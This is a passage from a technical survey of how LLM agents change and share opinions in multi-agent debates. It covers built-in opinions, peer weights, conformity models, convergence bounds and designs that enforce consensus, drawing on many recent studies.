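Models differ widely in how often they change their answers when working alone. On the same set of questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so 12 percent of the time and Qwen3-Plus 74 percent. The rate also depends on the wording of the request. On another set of questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8 percent of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7 percent when told to reconsider. A control should therefore use the same request as the discussion but leave out the peers' messages.

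Nasim and Fay (2026), in *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, ran rival persuasion campaigns on networks of agents and compared them with runs that had no campaign. On some claims, drift in the runs without campaigns accounted for a sizeable part of the campaigns' apparent effect. Opinions in those runs also consistently became less diverse. But the agents still read one another's posts, so the comparison isolates the effect of the campaigns without separating peer influence from built-in opinion.

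### What b may contain

Probine and colleagues regard b as a useful component of the rule and warn against calling it the model's real opinion. They say b may combine the model's prior views, the effects of safety training and of the prompts, the language typical of a topic, and features of the scoring method.

Until an agent posts, its score comes from the sentence in the prompt that assigned its stance. If the scoring model tends to rate posts higher than such sentences, every agent's first post will look like a move toward a higher b. Probine and colleagues rated 100 Llama posts on climate change themselves and found the automatic scores accurate for strongly supportive posts but noisier for sceptical ones.

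The prompts also reminded agents of their assigned stance before each post and described that stance as stable. If anything, this should have raised the weight on first opinions, but that weight never exceeded 0.04. Different prompts might still change how much weight agents give their peers relative to b.

Brockers and colleagues separate some of these influences by varying both agents' starting opinions in two-agent dialogues and asking about each statement and its negation. They model each change in opinion as a sum of pulls toward the other agent, a default view of the topic, agreement with whatever the statement says, and, for the second speaker, the first speaker's opening position.

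Taken alone, the default view explained more of the opinion changes than any other influence in all six models, and it was often close to the model's answer when it had no assigned opinion. Default views clustered near the scientific consensus on scientific questions and were nearer to neutral on matters of taste. Peer influence was relatively strong in GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, but these two models changed their opinions least, so peers accounted for a larger share of a small movement. The two Grok agents hardly moved closer together.

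Brockers and colleagues also changed the training, which is better evidence about the source of b than any fit. They trained five copies of Mixtral on Telegram messages about climate change, each on messages with a different stance. The copies' default views moved in the same order as the training stances. The copy trained on strong disagreement was drawn toward disagreement, unlike any of the models they compared that lacked this training. Training can therefore produce a built-in opinion. By the proof above, copies trained toward different opinions should also keep disagreeing, as long as the pulls toward those opinions last.

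The pull toward the built-in opinion b may not last. In Brockers and colleagues' fits, most influences, including that of the default view, fade exponentially within a few rounds. The total pull over all rounds is then finite, so agents' opinions can stop changing before they reach b.

The topic also affects how much agents return to a built-in opinion. The agents in He and colleagues' discussions talked about an invented person, about whom they were unlikely to have a built-in opinion. This may be why DeGroot's rule fitted DeepSeek V3 so well.

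### A separate anchor for each agent

Pokharel and Dantu give each agent its own hidden anchor, a set of probabilities for the possible diseases, which they estimate from the discussion. They ran each of ten cases three times with each model, for a total of 90 runs. The table shows how well their rule and DeGroot's explain changes in opinion, both in the runs used for fitting and in a new run of the same case.

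| Model | Hidden anchor, fitted runs (R²) | Hidden anchor, new run (R²) | DeGroot, new run (R²) | Cases where hidden anchor predicts best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 8 of 10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 7 of 10 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.61 | −0.94 | 0.13 | 2 of 10 |

The good fits in the second column are weak evidence that all three models have hidden anchors. The rule has a free constant for every agent and disease, and each run supplies only five changes to estimate it from, so a good fit is almost guaranteed. On new runs, the hidden anchor clearly helps only for Llama. For gpt-oss, it does much worse than always predicting the average change.

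Pokharel and Dantu attribute the difference to where the anchors lie. The estimated pull toward the anchor is about equally strong in all three models, at 0.34 to 0.36 per round. But Llama's anchors typically lie 0.33 outside the range of the agents' starting probabilities for the correct disease, compared with 0.10 for the other two models, so only Llama's opinions move far outside that range. On this account, gpt-oss is also anchored, but to its own first answer, as in the Friedkin–Johnsen rule. The evidence for that is weak, because DeGroot's rule, which has no anchor, predicted gpt-oss slightly better than the Friedkin–Johnsen rule did.

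Pokharel and Dantu inferred the anchors from stated probabilities, without looking for them inside the models, and they acknowledge that their estimates are uncertain. A fit to one run determines only the product of an anchor's position and the strength of its pull, so the position is unreliable whenever the pull is weak. The confidence interval for the strength included zero in 46 percent of cases for Llama and 87 percent for gpt-oss.

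It is also unclear why the agents would need separate anchors. All three were copies of one model with the same instructions, so training should have given them the same built-in opinion about a case. Any real differences between their anchors would have to come from chance or from what each agent had read and written. This matters because the agents are guaranteed to agree if they share an anchor and cannot agree otherwise.

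### When peers amplify a slight preference

In the linear rule, a shared built-in opinion determines the destination, and peers only affect the speed. If agents must choose between two options, peers can instead turn a slight preference into near-unanimity. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, adapts a model from the physics of magnets to show this. Let m be the average choice, with −1 and 1 standing for the two options. In a large group of identical agents,

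m(t+1) = tanh((k m(t) + f)/T)

Here k is the total strength of conformity to peers, f is each agent's own preference, and T is the amount of randomness. For language models, Okawa identifies T with the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each word. The approach is called "mean-field" because each agent responds to the group's average instead of to particular peers.

Near zero, tanh is almost a straight line, so each round multiplies a small lean by about k/T. The lean stays limited if k/T is below one, but if k/T is above one, it grows until almost everyone has made the same choice. For example, with T = 1, a preference of f = 0.05 makes an agent alone choose the favoured option 52.5 percent of the time. In a group, that share settles near 55 percent with k = 0.5 and reaches 98 percent within seven rounds with k = 2. The peers produce this agreement, and the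 preference determines its direction. Starting opinions can also matter. With k = 2, a group that starts almost entirely on the other side stays there.

In small groups the threshold is gradual. Okawa tested the prediction with 11 models, on tasks such as choosing between two symbols or assigning jobs to Jane or John. She adjusted the preference by changing the probability of one answer. At low temperatures, even weak preferences made groups nearly unanimous, often within a few rounds. Higher temperatures and sparser links weakened the effect.

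But low temperature can produce unanimity without any peer influence. If k is zero, m is tanh(f/T), which approaches 1 as T falls because every agent picks its slightly preferred option almost every time. Okawa's estimates of conformity are negative for the GPT models on the gender task, yet groups of GPT-4.1 Nano became nearly unanimous on it at low temperatures. Comparing later rounds with the first, when agents haven't yet seen one another's answers, helps separate peer influence from the effect of low temperature, but agents that answer repeatedly without peers would be a better control.

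Mixing models with different preferences weakened the consensus. Groups of three agents from a single model ended with average choices between −0.7 and 0.5, depending on the preference Okawa added. Groups that combined GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek stayed between −0.5 and 0.2. She had estimated each model's preference and conformity from the single-model groups alone, and those estimates closely predicted the mixed groups' behavior.

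## Whether AI agents' peer weights and links change between rounds

Whether peer weights stay constant matters in all three views of AI groups. Agents that average exactly still agree if their peer weights fade slowly enough. Agents whose updates contain constant errors can drift apart again as the weights fade. Agents with different built-in opinions end up further apart than they would with constant weights. In the earlier example, A and B would end up at their built-in opinions of 0.3 and 0.9 instead of at 0.5 and 0.7.

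### Counting answers as evidence

Peer weights will fade if an agent treats every answer it sees as one piece of evidence. The agent starts with a prior worth A answers and sees n more in each round, so by the end of round t it has counted A + nt. Its belief in an option is that option's share of the count. The new answers in round t therefore have a weight of

λ_t = n/(A + nt)

If A equals n, this weight is 1/(t+1), or 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. It falls because the agents count every answer equally, so each round's answers are a smaller share of the growing total. The sum of the weights still diverges, so agents on a connected network still agree. A strong prior makes the decline hard to see in a short discussion. If A is ten times n, the first three weights are 1/11, 1/12 and 1/13, which would look constant in almost any data.

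In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) model each language model in a debate as an agent with a count for every possible answer (together, the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution). In each round, the agent draws an answer at random, with probabilities proportional to its counts, then adds one to the matching count for each answer that it and its neighbours gave. In a two-agent debate, each round therefore adds one answer from the agent and one from its peer. If the initial counts sum to two, the peer weights are 1/4, 1/6, 1/8 and so on, as in the first example of fading.

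Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's belief in the correct answer is a martingale, a random quantity whose expected next value equals its current value, if the agents it counts have the same average belief as it does. If that average is p, a share p of the new answers should be correct, and adding them to a count in which the share is already p leaves it at p on average. Debate therefore doesn't make beliefs more accurate on average, and they conclude that essentially all of the gain in accuracy comes from majority voting.

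Identical agents who all see one another meet this condition, but three agents in a line may not. Suppose each starts with a count of one correct answer out of two, and only the first agent then answers correctly. Their beliefs become 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25. The average of the three is 0.383, which differs from the middle agent's belief of 0.4.

In the fully connected case, all agents add the same answers to the same prior, so their beliefs are identical in every round and the fading weights have no disagreement to remove. Their answers can still differ because each is drawn at random. Two agents who both settle at 0.6 on a yes-or-no question will keep giving different answers 48 percent of the time. Real groups tend to become more unanimous than that. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, ran three-agent debates for twelve rounds and found that agents who disagreed at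 first converged quickly and then mostly stayed in agreement. The counting model can produce this only if the prior is weak enough for the first few answers to push every agent's belief close to 0 or 1.

On sparser networks the beliefs differ, and they converge as the weights shrink. The random draws act like the message errors in Huang's systems, so the agents agree on a value that depends partly on those draws.

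Choi and colleagues tested the martingale result by tracking the average accuracy of five agents on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round, but it would also stay flat if the agents averaged with constant, equal weights or ignored one another, so the test can't show that peer weights fade.

The fading occurs even when answers have different weights. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) gives confident answers more weight and shows that belief in the correct answer then rises on average if confidence correlates with correctness. If C_t is the total evidence in round t, the product of the factors 1 − λ_t is A/(A + C_1 + … + C_t), which goes to zero exactly when the sum of the evidence over all rounds is infinite.

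The total evidence may stay finite if agents discount repetition. Peers in round 5 often repeat what they argued in round 4, and a listener without the bias that DeMarzo and colleagues describe would give the repetition little weight. Suppose an agent's prior and the first round's evidence are each worth A, and each later round's evidence is worth half as much as the one before. The evidence then totals 2A, so the weight on the prior never falls below a third. Two such agents who move toward their midpoint keep a third of their original gap. Under this mechanism, agents are more likely to agree fully if they fail to notice repetition.

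### What the prompt lets an agent remember

An agent can count past answers only if it has a record of them. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) ran groups of 25 agents for ten rounds and showed each agent only its own and its neighbours' texts from the previous round. The prompt covered no more rounds in round 9 than in round 2, so peer weights could fall only if the texts changed, for instance by becoming firmer. Choi and colleagues define debate similarly, with each agent answering from the question and the previous round's responses. Such a prompt doesn't contain the growing counts that Choi and colleagues use in their theory.

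A full transcript could let evidence accumulate, but it can also confuse a model. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), repeating every earlier round verbatim led Qwen3.5-4B agents to give "correct" or "identical" as their answer by round 3, so the researchers replaced the earlier rounds with one-line summaries. Most later changes of answer were not conformity. Of 648 agents that were right in round 1, 414 switched to an answer no peer had given in that round, and only 2 adopted a peer's answer. Treating all of these changes as peer influence would make estimates of the later weights badly wrong.

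### A belief layer that forgets

In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026) use a program outside the language model to update agents' beliefs. The program stores each agent's belief as a probability x. When an agent speaks, a language model turns x into a short comment. A second model call rates how strongly the comment supports one side, as a number e between 0 and 1. The program then updates the beliefs of every agent that heard the comment.

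The prior strength A, which represents stubbornness, is the number of comments that an agent's first opinion is worth. The forgetting factor φ is the share of the evidence heard so far that survives each update. The A counts behind the first opinion never fade. If S is the agent's total count, one more comment changes it to

S′ = φS + (1 − φ)A + 1

and changes the belief to

x′ = [φS x + (1 − φ)A x(0) + e] / S′

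When φ = 1, the agent forgets nothing. The x(0) term disappears, the count grows by one per comment, and comment t has weight 1/(A + t). This is evidence-counting again, and the sum of the weights diverges.

With φ below 1, the count stops growing at A + 1/(1 − φ), so the weight on each comment settles at a constant. But the first opinion now has a constant weight too, as in the Friedkin–Johnsen rule. For φ = 0.7, which Akbar and colleagues use in most of their runs, the long-run weights are:

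| Prior strength A | Current belief | New comment | First opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 16 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Agents who remember everything give each new comment less and less weight and end up agreeing. Those who forget old comments keep giving new ones the same weight but stay divided, because their first opinions never fade. If the counts behind those first opinions faded too, each agent would put 70 percent of the weight on its current belief and 30 percent on each new comment, and the group would agree quickly. A persona that appears in every prompt while older messages drop out may act like a first opinion that never fades.

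In the experiments, 20 agents discussed a transport policy for an invented town over 20 rounds. Some groups had stubborn agents (A = 16) at both extremes and pliable ones (A = 1) in between. For GPT-5.4 mini, the final variance was 0.053 with forgetting and about 0.0001 without it. Across four models, final beliefs with forgetting matched the Friedkin–Johnsen prediction (R² between 0.93 and 0.99).

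Akbar and colleagues also checked whether they could recover the prescribed stubbornness, A, from the agents' behaviour. They solved the update equation for A using the speaker's stored belief instead of the number that the listener's program had received, so any error had to come from the writing and reading of comments. For seven values of A from 0.5 to 32, the estimates were in the right order for every model, but most were too low, partly because the comments tended to exaggerate the speakers' beliefs. A prescribed 16 was estimated at 12.1 to 14.8, and a prescribed 1 at 0.3 to 0.5.

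This shows that text can convey a belief accurately enough for averaging to work. A program counts the evidence for the language models here, so the result isn't evidence that they do so on their own.

Small misreadings can also produce a drift that looks like a built-in opinion. Groups of very pliable agents (A = 0.1) started at an average of 0.50. The groups running on GPT-5.4 agreed on 0.50 and those on GPT-5.4 mini on 0.44, but those on Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed on 0.15 and those on Llama 4 Scout on 0.01. The topic was invented, and the updates were exact weighted averages of the appraised comments. But Llama's comments were consistently read as leaning toward one side, and pliable agents accumulated that error each round.

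### Before and after the first answer

When language models revise their own answers without such a layer, the largest change in peer weight may come when an agent first commits to an answer. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash assign blame in 1,000 personal disputes from a Reddit forum. Debates lasted up to four rounds and ended early if the models agreed.

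In synchronous debates, each model gave a verdict before seeing the others'. GPT-4.1 then changed its first verdict in 3.1 percent of disputes when it faced Claude and 0.6 percent when it faced Gemini. Claude and Gemini changed theirs in 28 to 41 percent of disputes. In round-robin debates, where models speak in turn, GPT-4.1 was much easier to influence. When Claude spoke first, nearly 90 percent of its debates with GPT-4.1 ended in agreement within one round, compared with about 40 percent when GPT-4.1 spoke first.

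Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimate inertia (a model's tendency to repeat its own last verdict) and conformity (its tendency to adopt verdicts it has seen). The table shows how much each factor multiplies the odds that a model chooses a given verdict.

| Model | Own last verdict | Each matching verdict from earlier rounds | Each matching verdict earlier in the same round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
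| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |

GPT-4.1 has both the highest inertia and the highest conformity within a round. One explanation is that it follows others readily until it has given its own verdict, which it then tends to keep.

Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, found a similar jump in two open models' answer probabilities on survey questions. Before answering, Qwen3.8-27B assigned a probability of 45.9 percent to the option it went on to choose. Once its answer was in the prompt, that probability rose to 93.0 percent. For Inkling, it rose from 77.7 to 98.7 percent. After that, the probabilities barely changed from turn to turn. Some of the jump may come from the model repeating an answer it can see in its prompt, but the next round's prompt would have the same effect.

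Across all the committees Qian tested, members switched options in only 4.1 to 5.2 percent of turns, and their final option matched their first in 92.2 to 96.6 percent of comparisons. Many members already agreed with each other, so low switching rates alone don't prove that peer weights are low. But switching stayed rare even when a member received a private instruction to argue against its peer. The peers changed their option in 7.7 percent of those cases, compared with 6.4 percent without the instruction.

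The arguments did have an effect that the chosen option doesn't show. After forced opposition, Qwen's agreement with its own earlier statement fell from 6.76 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale, while Inkling's fell only from 6.99 to 6.79. A study that recorded only the chosen option would usually find a realized weight of zero for both. Expressed agreement with a peer is an even worse measure of the peer's influence. Under friendly instructions, 71 to 96 percent of replies strongly agreed with a peer's message, compared with 10 to 19 percent under hostile ones, although final options rarely changed.

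### Rising confidence

Confidence may also rise as a debate goes on. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates between ten models and privately asked each debater after every speech how likely it was to win. The average rose from 72.9 percent to 77.7 percent and then 83.3 percent. When models debated copies of themselves and the prompt put the odds at exactly 50 percent, the average also rose, from 50.0 percent to 57.1 percent.

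This experiment doesn't measure whether an agent gives its peers less weight as it becomes more confident, though that might well happen. The models had assigned sides and couldn't switch, and confidence in winning differs from belief in the motion. Every version of the experiment also had an opponent, so the rise in confidence might come from speaking several times rather than from hearing opposing arguments.

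### One weight for every round

Most studies that estimate peer influence assume that it doesn't change between rounds, or they combine the rounds:

| Study | Treatment of rounds |
|---|---|
| He and colleagues | One weight matrix for 20 rounds |
| Probine and colleagues | One set of weights per model and topic |
| Bause and colleagues | One set of weights per question |
| Sachdeva and van Nuenen | One set of inertia and conformity values per model |
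| Hao and colleagues | A single round of revision |
| Qian | Rates of change pooled over turns |
| Abedini and colleagues | Weights refitted as each round is added |
| Brockers and colleagues | Most influences fade exponentially |

None of these studies reports a separate peer weight for each round. Sachdeva and van Nuenen's model makes peer influence build up over rounds, because conformity depends on a running count of earlier verdicts. If a peer has given the same verdict in three earlier rounds, Claude's odds of choosing that verdict are about 3.2 times as high, whereas the effect of Claude's own last verdict stays the same.

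If the exponential fading that Brockers and colleagues found also applied to peer influence in long discussions, it could keep agents from reaching consensus, because exponentially fading weights have a finite sum. But a few rounds aren't enough to distinguish it from fading that still allows consensus. For example, if two agents move toward their midpoint with λ_t = 1/(t+1), the first four weights are 0.50, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.20. If the weights instead fall by 26 percent per round, they are 0.50, 0.37, 0.27 and 0.20. After four rounds, the agents have 20 percent of their original gap left in the first case and 18 percent in the second. In the long run, the first gap vanishes, while the second stops shrinking at about 10 percent.

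A falling rate of revision also does not show that any agent's peer weight is fading, because debates that end on agreement leave only the harder disputes for later rounds. For example, an agent might have a 50 percent chance per round of changing its verdict in half of the disputes and a 10 percent chance in the other half, with any change ending the debate. The overall rate would then be 30 percent in the first round of revision, 24 percent in the second and 19 percent in the third, even though the chance of a change in each remaining dispute stayed the same.

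Near-agreement also makes weights hard to estimate, as in He and colleagues' groups. In the earlier example with peer weights of 1/4, 1/6, 1/8 and so on, A moves by 0.15 in the first round but by less than 0.003 in the tenth, which is smaller than the differences of up to 0.005 between Dhayalkar's repeated readings. Akbar and colleagues had the same difficulty even though they could read the stored beliefs directly. The share of updates informative enough to estimate stubbornness was 76 percent with forgetting but only 12 percent without it, when the agents nearly agreed. The lasting agreement in Batra and colleagues' twelve-round debates is uninformative about the weights for the same reason.

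### Designed links and effective influence

Designers can control who reads whom. Fadel and colleagues drew each network once and kept it for all ten rounds. If such a network is connected at the start, it stays connected in every round. But the theorem requires the agents to be connected by links with nonzero weight, and an agent can read a message without being influenced by it.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, therefore describe two networks, one for what agents could read and one for whose opinions they use. In their model, agent i's weight on source j is proportional to

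(exposure of i to j × social power of j)^(1/β)

where β is the width of attention. If an agent is equally exposed to sources with social power of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a β of 1 gives them exactly those weights. With β = 0.3, the weights are 0.81, 0.15 and 0.04. The model recomputes them each round as new messages arrive.

In this formula every source keeps some weight, but the experiments with language models cut some links completely. Each agent saw only the smallest set of peers that accounted for at least 90 percent of its weight, so an agent with weights of 0.81, 0.15 and 0.04 would not have seen the third source. Liu and colleagues studied the effects of imposing narrow attention, but did not measure how narrow the models' attention is when they can read everything.

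In the analysed case of narrow attention, nearly every agent has the same main source, so influence is concentrated in at most two agents, however large the group. Such a group can still agree. But if each half of the group concentrated on a different leader, and the leaders listened mainly to their own followers, the weight between the halves could be too small to bring them to agreement in a discussion of ordinary length.

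A message's influence also depends on who it is attributed to. Batra and colleagues found that identical text affected a model differently when they attributed it to the model itself instead of another agent, so self-weight depends partly on labelling. A stated track record affected the models more than professional status did, and a peer's reasoning had more influence than its answer alone. An agent that only counted answers would ignore these differences. Dhayalkar found that confident or hedged wording also changes realized weights.

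The theorem for changing links requires a minimum weight on every active link, but the order in which an agent reads arguments can make a link's weight drop to zero. In one of Fadel and colleagues' methods for preserving diversity, each agent responds twice, once with the arguments for one side first and once with the other side first. The agent changes its position only if both responses move it in the same direction, and then by the smaller of the two amounts. If the responses conflict, what the agent read has no effect on its recorded position that round. This method preserved more variance than the two others they tried, but it mostly delayed the loss of diversity by about a round.

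Their comparison with isolated agents suggests that the designed links usually carry some influence. In 98 of 108 runs, groups ended with less variance than the same agents working alone, although agents working alone also lost 44 percent of their variance on average. How much each link contributed is harder to determine. Probine and colleagues warn that a fitted weight matrix mixes the agents' behaviour with the structure of their network, so weights measured on one network may not apply to another, even with the same model and prompts.

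## Checking the conditions on a real system, or building agents that meet them

No finite run can show whether peer weights sum to infinity, even if a developer can measure the weights without error. Suppose that for 99 rounds, two agents each move a share λ_t = 1/(t+1) of the way to their midpoint in round t. If this pattern continues, the shares sum to infinity and the agents approach full agreement. If the shares instead start halving every round from round 100, their sum is finite and part of the disagreement lasts forever. The first 99 rounds are the same in both cases. Watching agents ignore each other for 99 rounds wouldn't rule out an infinite sum either, because they might start listening in the next round.

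The developer rarely needs to know. After 99 rounds the gap is 1 percent of its original size, and under exact averaging it cannot grow again, whatever the later weights are. A more useful goal is a bound on the spread after a stated number of rounds. The earlier bound for agents who sometimes leave the range needs only κ, the share of the spread that every round removes, and δ, the size of the errors:

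D(T) ≤ (1 − κ)^T D(0) + (2δ/κ) · (1 − (1 − κ)^T)

### Estimating κ and δ

A developer could estimate the two numbers as follows:

1. Fix the model, the instructions, the number of peers, the amount of earlier discussion each agent can read, and the method for turning answers into numbers.
2. Choose starting opinions that cover the whole range, including full agreement and opposite extremes. Run one round from each set.
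3. Repeat these rounds with the same request to reconsider but no peer messages.
4. Take δ as the largest distance by which any new opinion leaves the range of current opinions. Then compute 1 − (D′ − 2δ)/D for every round that starts with some disagreement, where D is the spread before the round and D′ the spread after it. The smallest result is κ.
5. Test both numbers on prompts and models that played no part in steps 2 to 4.

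Dhayalkar's grid of opinion pairs is a good template for the second step. His whole experiment took 9,135 measurements per model and ran on one consumer graphics card. Larger groups need more measurements. Five agents with seven possible opinions each have 16,807 combinations, or 462 if the agents are interchangeable and message order has no effect.

Testing single rounds is enough only if later rounds work the same way. If each agent sees only the previous round, the model applies the same function every time, so the results of a short test can apply to a long discussion. If agents read a growing transcript, the sample has to include transcripts as long as the longest planned discussion, because agents may respond to their peers less after reading twenty rounds than after two.

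The third step affects how to interpret the bound, but not its value. If the spread shrinks just as fast without peers, as it can when agents share a built-in opinion, κ doesn't measure peer influence.

Suppose the largest exit is 0.02, and in the worst sampled round the spread falls only from 0.50 to 0.44. Then κ is 1 − (0.44 − 0.04)/0.50, or 0.2. For a group with a starting spread of 0.9, the bound is:

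| Rounds | Largest possible spread |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 0.21 |
| Limit | 0.20 |

That guarantee is modest, since one agent could still be at 0.3 and another at 0.7 after five rounds. To guarantee a long-run spread of 0.1 with the same κ, the developer would need a δ of at most 0.01. Even the small measurement error in Dhayalkar's readings could account for half of that limit, and agents that state their confidence in steps of 0.05 could exceed the limit through rounding alone.

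Shared drift can make the bound even weaker. If all agents start at 0.5 and move to 0.7, δ is 0.2 even though they still agree perfectly. The bound only requires that D′ never exceed (1 − κ)D + 2δ, so a developer who cares only about agreement can ignore the exits and look for values of κ and δ that satisfy this inequality in every sampled round. Several pairs usually will, and the best is the one that gives the lowest bound at the planned number of rounds. A developer who also cares where the group ends up still needs to consider the exits.

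### Why the worst sampled round is not a guarantee

The largest error in a sample is usually smaller than the largest possible error. If the inequality holds in all of 300 held-out rounds, each from a separate discussion, the developer can be 95 percent confident that it fails in fewer than 1 percent of such rounds. But at a failure rate of 1 percent, about 5 percent of five-round discussions would still contain a failure.

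Even this statement applies only to rounds like those in the sample. A model tested on a grid of values might respond quite differently to 0.57 than to the neighboring grid points, 0.50 and 0.65. Peers that write free text can also produce far more messages than anyone can test. Even small effects can matter, since Dhayalkar found that some differences in wording had no statistically detectable effect in single exchanges but moved the simulated groups a long way over thirty rounds.

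Testing on held-out models is at least as important as testing on held-out prompts. In Dhayalkar's groups of 12 real agents, changing the network moved a model's final average on false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. Fits by He and colleagues showed that larger models differ too. A passing result on one model is therefore weak evidence about its replacement, even if both come from the same company.

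An occasional failure does limited damage. If one bad round adds 0.3 to the spread and the inequality then holds again with κ = 0.2, at most about 0.1 of that addition remains five rounds later. Repeated failures are worse, for example if a certain topic always makes the agents move apart.

### Putting the contraction in the code

A developer can have a program enforce κ instead of estimating it. Each agent proposes a new opinion, and the program moves any proposal outside the current range of opinions to the nearest end of that range. It then sets the agent's opinion to 80 percent of the adjusted proposal plus 20 percent of the group's current average. The average is the same for every agent, so it cancels when we subtract one agent's new opinion from another's. The adjusted proposals differ by at most D, the width of the current range, so the new spread is at most 0.8 D, whatever the agents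 propose.

Starting from 0.9, the spread is at most 0.30 after five rounds and 0.10 after ten, and it goes to zero. The program could also make the weight on the average decrease as 1/(t+1). Anyone who reads the code could then confirm that the sum of these weights diverges, which they could not establish by watching the agents. Akbar and colleagues' belief layer is another program that controls the update.

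The guarantee covers only the stored numbers, though, and the language model's text may not match them. An agent whose stored opinion is 0.4 may keep writing arguments for 0.9. If the agents' final product is a report, agreement among the numbers is of little use unless the report matches them.

Three theories from 2026 address how to design groups that reliably converge. Each focuses on a rule for how the group should work rather than on whether language models happen to average, but the theories differ in how much of that rule a program enforces.

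### Switching networks as disagreement falls

In *A Control-Theoretic Approach for Resource-Aware Consensus in Multi-Agent AI*, Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas (2026) propose a controller that switches between two communication networks. When every agent reads every other, the group agrees quickly but processes a lot of text. In a ring, the group processes less text per round but agrees more slowly. The controller uses the full network while disagreement is above a threshold η, then switches to the ring until disagreement falls to a tolerance ε.

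They measure disagreement as a typical distance from the group's average, which we can call d. Let g₁ and g₂ be the contraction factors of the full network and the ring. The group needs at most

K₁ = ln(d(0)/η) / ln(1/g₁) and K₂ = ln(η/ε) / ln(1/g₂)

rounds in the two phases, each rounded up. Multiplying each number by the cost of a round gives a budget that is certain to be enough. The proof assumes that the agents average exactly, that the rows and columns of each weight matrix sum to one, and that both networks reduce disagreement in every round. It also assumes that all agents update together and that messages arrive without delay.

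Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas tested the scheme on five agents planning the software for an emergency medical app. The agents had roles with conflicting priorities, such as security and low cost, and each stated six preferences as numbers between 0 and 1. The prompts gave the averaging weights and told the agents to move toward consensus, but the agents chose their own new numbers. Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas write that the guarantees of their theorems apply to this system. They would apply only if the models actually averaged with the stated weights.

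Their results suggest that the models did not. The table compares the contraction factors implied by the stated weights with the average factors implied by the first and last disagreement in each run:

| | Full network | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| Stated weights | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

With the stated weights, the full network would have brought the groups within the 0.05 tolerance in two or three rounds. GPT needed twelve rounds and Gemini needed nine. Claude ran out of its token budget after nine rounds, with disagreement at 0.055. The full network's advantage over the ring was also much smaller than the weights imply.

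The assumption that every round reduces disagreement also failed. In GPT's run on the full network, disagreement rose after rounds 7 and 9. In other tests without the instruction to compromise, disagreement often rose, and some groups ran out of budget.

Switching still looked useful. GPT agreed in 9 rounds with switching, 12 on the full network and 17 on the ring, and switching used the fewest tokens. Gemini took 14 rounds with switching and 9 on the full network, which used only slightly more tokens. These are single runs, so chance may explain some of the differences. Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas also show that Claude's failure is consistent with their budget formula, but they estimated the contraction factor and the cost from the failed run. A real test would require estimating both beforehand, and they call a method for doing so an essential next step.

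### Penalising distance from the neighbours

*Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (Vojnović, 2026) makes averaging part of each agent's objective. An agent's opinion is a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. In each round, the agent looks for the distribution that maximises how often its responses beat the neighbours' responses, judged by the agent's own preferences, minus a penalty for moving away from the neighbours. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

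This problem has an exact solution. The agent takes a weighted average of its neighbours' log-probabilities, and possibly its own, then raises the probabilities of the responses it prefers and rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. The averaging is linear in the log-probabilities by construction, and the preferences shift the result by a limited amount.

Measure disagreement by the largest gap between two agents' log-probabilities for the same response, before rescaling. If all agents have the same β, Vojnović proves that

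next disagreement ≤ γ · current disagreement + P/β, with γ = τ(A)(1 + 1/(2β))

Here A is the matrix of weights that agents put on one another, and τ(A) is one minus the smallest overlap between two rows, as before. P measures how much the agents' preferences differ. If γ is below one, disagreement shrinks until it is at most P/(β(1 − γ)). The formula has the same form as the bound with κ and δ, except that the constant term comes from differences in preference instead of errors. Agents with identical preferences approach full agreement, though their shared opinion may keep moving.

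In Vojnović's three-agent example, τ(A) is 0.8, so β has to be above 2. With β = 5, the theorem allows a residual disagreement of up to 1.21, but in simulation the disagreement settled at about 0.15. With β = 15, the limit was 0.28 and the simulated disagreement was 0.05. A larger β brings the agents closer together but also weakens the effect of their preferences in each round.

If the penalty's reference point is each agent's own original version instead of its neighbours' current opinions, the agents generally keep different opinions, much as agents with different built-in opinions do. Standard training from human preferences uses a fixed reference of this kind, so a developer who wants agreement would have to replace it.

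The theorem's conditions are demanding for a language model, which must find the exact best distribution over a fixed set of responses, separately for each prompt, in every round. Vojnović illustrates this theorem only with the numerical example. The same paper's experiment with real language models tests a different theorem, in which the standard for judging responses never changes.

### Checking proposals instead of averaging them

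*Local Work, Global Progress* (Ilin and Richtárik, 2026) studies agents that build something together, such as a plan for many robots, without averaging anything. Each agent owns one part and proposes changes to it while the other parts stay fixed. A program called the verifier computes the loss of the whole plan with each proposed change, and a coordinator accepts only changes that lower this loss.

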